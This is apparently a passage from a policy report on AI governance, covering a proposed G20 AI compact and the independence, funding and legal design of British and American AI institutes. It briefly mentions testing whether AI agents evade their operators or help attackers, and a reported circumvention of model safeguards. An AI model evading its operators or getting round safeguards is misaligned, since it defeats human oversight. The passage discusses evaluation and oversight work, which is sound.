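Britain now wants a stronger international agreement on AI. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

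Burnham gave MPs more detail on 30 November. He hopes that leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four proposed safeguards:

- people should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene;
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents;
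- independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks;
- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

The British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could further delay the statute that ministers promised Britain's AI institute in 2024, in which case Britain would be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet written into its own law.

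Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to apply. The comparison is encouraging in that G20 leaders did get tougher bank rules. But they could give the work to the Basel Committee, which had more than 30 years of experience and whose members could give orders to banks. The AI network is two years old, and only one of its members, the EU, has comparable powers over AI companies. The network also lacks China, a G20 member, and includes Kenya and Singapore, which are not in the G20.

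For now, the technical work is going to the British institute rather than the network. Burnham expects the institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute has the expertise, but it is part of the British government, so other governments may see its proposals as part of a British prime minister's campaign. A proposal from all ten members would be harder to dismiss on those grounds, but it would probably be weaker because the Americans would have helped to write it.

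Trump's remark doesn't rule out an agreement, because the American government is working on some of the same problems. In November its AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The two countries could adopt similar reporting rules without the United States accepting anything it would call global regulation. Agreement on outside experts would be harder if it gave foreign testers a say over American models. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, also lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

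### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Both readings predict another meeting of the same ten members, so such a meeting would not help to decide between them. The guidance on agents will probably be more informative. If it covers how to test whether an agent will evade its operators or help an attacker, and how governments should interpret the results, the network will have kept some of its original purpose. Guidance that only helps businesses check whether an agent completes its tasks reliably would support the critics.

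The favourable reading also depends on the measurement work being useful. The members could repeat their first joint test, with each institute following the new manual, and see whether their scores for the same model are closer than in 2024. American participation would make the result more convincing, since American companies make most of the leading models.

The strongest evidence would be cooperation that goes against a member's own interests. For example, the American institute might tell its Canadian and Japanese counterparts about a serious flaw in an American model before its release, or the network might publish a joint report that names an American model with such a flaw. A joint report on a Chinese model would be much weaker evidence, because the American institute already publishes reports on Chinese models.

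The British institute describes itself as the network's coordinator for 2026, and who takes the role next will be another sign of whether the network can last. It will depend less on one government's interest if another member takes over and the meetings and guidance continue. If Britain keeps the role only because no other member wants it, the network could fade as soon as a British minister moves the institute's staff to other work.

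## Legal and organisational protections an AI institute could be given

An AI institute that ministers could not redirect or silence would be a steadier partner for its foreign counterparts, but voters would have less control over it. Whether it should be independent therefore depends on what it does.

### When a democracy should delegate

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed seven tests for handing a task to an independent agency in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. After a wide public debate, a legislature should delegate only if:

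- it can specify the goal;
- society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost;
- politicians would struggle to keep to a settled policy themselves;
- there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and outside experts can judge them;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values;
- the legislature is able to oversee the agency;
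- society can give the agency's officials enough esteem that they want to protect their reputations.

Independence is justified only if there is a commitment problem, such as the temptation to soften a report about a leading domestic company. The need for expertise in a subject as difficult as AI is not enough by itself, because experts can advise a minister who then decides.

*Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023), a set of slides based on the book, argues that a government gives up a benefit to the public when it keeps control of a task that passes the tests. It also argues that if a government delegates a task that cannot pass, no redesign of the agency will make the arrangement legitimate.

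The table applies five of the tests to three tasks an AI institute might have. The answers are judgements, and others could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

| Test | Testing models and reporting | Setting standards | Blocking releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific goal | Yes, for named dangers | Yes for methods, no for acceptable risk | Only if the law defines a threshold |
| Settled preferences | Largely, for weapons and cyber-attacks | Partly | No |
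| Commitment problem | Yes | Some | Yes, probably the strongest |
| Tools that work | Partly | Partly | Unproven |
| No big choices about gains and losses | Mostly | Depends on the standard | No |

Testing is the task best suited to delegation. Finding out whether a model helps a beginner make a nerve agent, and reporting the answer, is a specific task that few voters would want changed after an election. Work on bias is harder to delegate because people disagree about which answers are biased. The narrower British remit of 2025 may therefore suit an independent body better than the original one did, although that was not why ministers narrowed it.

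Decisions about standards need to be divided into technical ones, such as how many times to repeat a test, and political ones, such as how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product.

Commitment is the strongest argument for giving an institute the power to block releases, but the case for this power is weak on almost every other criterion. A government that has promised to stop dangerous models will be under great pressure to allow a release when the model belongs to its most valuable company. But stopping the model could also cost investors billions, help a foreign competitor and delay a tool that hospitals want. A legislature could make some of these trade-offs itself, instead of leaving them to officials, by writing a threshold into law. Tucker suggests something similar for financial stability, with a legal limit on how often society should expect a crisis like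 that of 2008.

Bank supervision doesn't fully pass these tests either. Money and Banking points out that American law sets no numerical goal for financial stability and that much of the evidence is confidential, but still considers the case for the Fed's independence compelling. Falling short on some tests therefore needn't rule out independence for an AI institute, but it does suggest granting independence for testing first and leaving release decisions to ministers, or to a regulator with a threshold set in law.

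### Scoring the head of an institute

The central bank index gives a rough measure of a director's job security. The codebook in Romelli's *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (2024) includes Cukierman and colleagues' four questions about the head of the bank. Applying them to AI institutes is only illustrative, because economists designed them for central bank statutes and neither the British nor the American institute has a statute.

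Both institutes score 0 on every question:

- **Term:** no law fixes one.
- **Appointer:** a minister, or an official who answers to one, chooses the director.
- **Dismissal:** no law gives the director special protection.
- **Other offices:** no law bars the director from holding another government post. Arvind Raman took on the American institute while running NIST, as Bennet reported.

The result is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0. This probably understates the job security of a British director, because the index ignores ordinary employment law, under which civil servants can normally challenge an unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal.

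H.R. 9363, the House bill to write the American institute into law, would also leave the score at 0. The bill doesn't mention dismissal, and in American law an official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them unless a statute says otherwise. A literal reading of the index would give the bill 0.25, because a law that doesn't mention dismissal earns full marks on that question.

Stronger rules would change the score as follows:

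| Rules for the director | Term | Appointer | Dismissal | Other offices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-year term | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Removal only for cause | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Both, and no other government post | 0.50 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The score in the last row is the same as that of the Bank of England's governor in the 1980s, when the Bank had no control over interest rates. An institute's director could have the same job security while a minister still decided what the institute tested and published.

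Giving the legislature a say in appointing an AI institute's leaders would help protect its independence. Britain does this at the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official economic forecasts. The Chancellor appoints the OBR's leaders, but a House of Commons committee can veto their appointment or dismissal (Kopits, 2011, *Independent Fiscal Institutions*).

### Hungary's fiscal council

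The OBR is a fiscal council, an independent body that checks a government's budget plans. Like an AI testing institute, and unlike a central bank, such a council can't give orders, so its influence depends on publishing what it finds.

Hungary created a fiscal council in November 2008 as part of a financial rescue programme supported by the IMF and the EU. Its three members had non-renewable nine-year terms, which would have spanned more than two elections. Parliament elected them unanimously and could remove them only for cause. Even if nothing barred them from other government posts, they would score (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.83 + 0) / 4 = 0.58 on the same four questions.

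The council started work early, in 2009. During the debate on the 2010 budget, its staff took three days to estimate the cost of about 300 amendments. They found that most broke a rule against adding to the deficit, and published the calculations.

In 2010 the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament. That November the country's Fiscal Council judged the forecasts in the new government's budget far too optimistic. A Fidesz member of parliament proposed cutting almost all of the council's funding. The government went further, and by the end of the year Parliament had abolished the council's staff, replaced its members and greatly reduced its duties. The official reason was to save money.

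Nine-year terms did not help, because Parliament could rewrite the law that granted them. The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch fiscal councils protested in a joint letter, and more than 700 academics and public figures signed a petition. Financial markets also reacted badly, but the government went ahead.

Kopits chaired the council, so he is hardly neutral. He reports that the same government tried to remove the governor of the central bank and failed. The European Central Bank objected that this would break an EU treaty, which Hungary's parliament could not change alone. Kopits thinks only similar EU rules could have saved the fiscal council.

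The council also lacked secure political support at home. The main opposition party, Fidesz, had not supported the law that created the council, even though Fidesz members voted for the people who ran it. Kopits advises new councils to start work quickly and expects them to need at least two electoral cycles to prove that they are impartial. The US Congressional Budget Office earned its reputation only after it had criticised Republican and Democratic administrations equally.

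Hungary's new constitution later required the weakened council's prior consent to the government's budget, as The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* explains. By then the council had lost the staff and independence it needed to use this veto impartially. Its members were an unpaid, part-time chair with close ties to Fidesz and the heads of two other state bodies.

Few governments have a two-thirds majority, but a British government needs only a simple majority to repeal a statute. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has survived partly because ignoring it can be expensive. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and investors demanded sharply higher interest rates to lend to the government. In 2024 a new government passed a law to stop ministers from bypassing the OBR. No group with comparable power over a government's finances relies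 on the AI institutes' findings.

### Comparing the designs

Proposals since 2024 would protect different parts of an institute's work:

| Design | What it protects | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Statute within the host department | The institute's existence and tasks | The minister still controls the director |
| Arm's-length body | Daily decisions | Needs legislation; ministers still control the money |
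| Independent regulator | Decisions about particular companies | Unelected officials may decide who gains and loses |
| Multi-year funding | Hiring and long projects | Less frequent scrutiny of spending |
| Duty to publish | Findings | Careless publication could help attackers |
| Legal access to models | The ability to test | Needs penalties that a government is willing to use |
| International secretariat | Records, meetings and shared methods | Cannot obtain a model or keep a member from leaving |

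The main American proposals of 2026 would keep the institute inside the Commerce Department. A Senate bill announced in February would formally establish it at NIST (Senator Young's office, 2026) by adding it to NIST's statute (U.S. Senate, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from June, would also give it a legal basis (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but the Commerce Secretary would still choose the director (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

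Unusually, the House Science Committee's working text of H.R. 9363 would require the White House to include the institute's director in any process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This protection might have helped in July 2026, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security weaknesses. The Commerce Department took part but the institute did not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

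The text would also let the Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay scale, at salaries up to the vice president's. Roll Call reported that Representative Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment.

In 2024, British ministers promised to make the country's AI institute an arm's-length body. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go further and make it an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. A petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, calls for the institute to have legal authority to test models before release and block dangerous ones.

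In June 2026, according to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords asked for a similar power. The peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models and that the company had released one of them "regardless". But in April the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, Hansard records.

*Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) promotes a bill that would instead create a separate AI Authority to coordinate regulators and watch for risks they miss. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, cites research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. That is strong support, but it doesn't show that people agree on which models to block.

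Separating testing from enforcement makes engineers more likely to tell testers about weaknesses, because the testers cannot use that information to stop a release. However, a separate regulator may not understand the results as well as the people who produced them. Tucker's principles offer a compromise in which one agency handles both testing and enforcement, but different people investigate and decide.

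The draft Great American AI Act would authorise funding of $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. An endowment would be more secure. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes one for a private research institution with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. At an annual spending rate of 4%, the endowment would have to start at $300 million. Donors could not take the money back, but the institution could not replace an AI institute because it would study companies' incentives and government policy rather than test models.

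Wallsten supports his case by saying that the original American institute was "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years. "Repurposed" is fair, but "dismantled" is too strong because the institute went on to complete more than 40 evaluations.

A duty to publish would prevent officials from halting the American institute's reports again. Senator Budd has asked for publication to resume, but H.R. 9363 would let the director decide whether to publish. The bill would also forbid the institute to release information supplied by a company without that company's consent. Congress would need to narrow that clause, or companies could keep some embarrassing findings secret. A workable rule might require the institute to publish a short summary within 60 days of a model's release, but withhold technical details until the developer had fixed any problems found.

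Car safety ratings show how publishing test results can build support for testing. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars and publishes the results. That agency is part of the Transportation Department, so it is not independent in Tucker's sense. But it can buy cars from dealers without asking the manufacturers, and drivers who use its ratings have a reason to want the tests to continue.

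A legal right of access would let an AI institute test models much as a car safety agency can buy a car and test it. But such a right needs a penalty for refusal. In Hungary, public bodies had to answer the fiscal council's requests for data within two weeks, and their cooperation was still mixed.

Legislators have given much less attention to a permanent secretariat for the international network. H.R. 9363 would let the American director share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that the law treats as adversaries, but it would not create a joint office. China has proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which Wallsten describes as an alternative to the Western-led summits and institutes, so it would be more of a rival to the network than a secretariat for it.

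If the British Parliament had time for only a short bill, the best first measures would probably be a duty to publish summaries and a committee veto over the director's dismissal. Neither needs much money or gives officials power over companies. Ministers could still disagree with the institute, but they would find it harder to suppress a report or remove the director quietly.

### Objections to independence

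An institute that leaves its ministry may lose the minister's help, which is a serious drawback because ministers helped the British institute get access to models. But being part of a department does not guarantee influence, as Gold Eagle showed. A statute can preserve some useful links, including security clearances and a right to attend government meetings, but it can't ensure a minister's continued interest. Being part of a ministry is probably most valuable in an institute's first few years, before it has a reputation. The British institute is now three years old and has tested dozens of models, so it has less to lose from separation than it did in 2023.

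Democratic control is a harder problem. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker observes that people can vote out a government but not an unelected regulator, and that courts can't make up for this. The objection is strong against an institute that could block releases but much weaker against one that only tests and reports, because elected politicians would still decide on releases.

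Tucker would also let politicians overrule an agency if the law sets out when they may do so and the legislature is informed. Under this rule, a minister could order an institute to withhold a report but would have to tell Parliament. Ministerial control does not ensure such openness today, as Byrne's committee found when it asked to meet the British institute.

Freedom from ministers could leave an institute more dependent on the companies it tests. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argues that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Both institutes need the companies' models and recruit from their staff. The companies are also among their most powerful allies. The Associated Press reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American institute more money and support. If an institute seeks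 allies, as the Hungarian lesson suggests, its strongest ones may be the companies it tests.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. An AI version without a similar supervisor would be independent of ministers but not of the industry. Public funding and a waiting period before testers could join the companies would reduce the industry's influence. A legal right of access to models would probably help most, because companies could no longer respond to a critical report by withholding their next model.

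A statute might fix an institute's task before anyone knows what that task should be. Wallsten finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use: making systems pursue the intended goals, testing for dangerous abilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to govern AI. A law written for the chatbots of 2023 might have left out the agents that testers now worry about.

H.R. 9363 would require the institute to publish a definition of the systems it covers and update it when necessary. That is sensible, but the director would write the definition in consultation with the White House and the intelligence agencies, and the Secretary could dismiss the director. A vague mandate also lets politicians change an agency's policy just by changing its leaders, which is partly why Tucker wants specific objectives.

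A law can give an institute a lasting purpose and still require regular review of the details. The Bank of Canada's statute, for example, has no expiry date, but the Bank and the government review their agreement on the inflation target every five years. An AI institute could review its list of dangers more often, perhaps every two years, without having to persuade a legislature each time that it should continue to exist.
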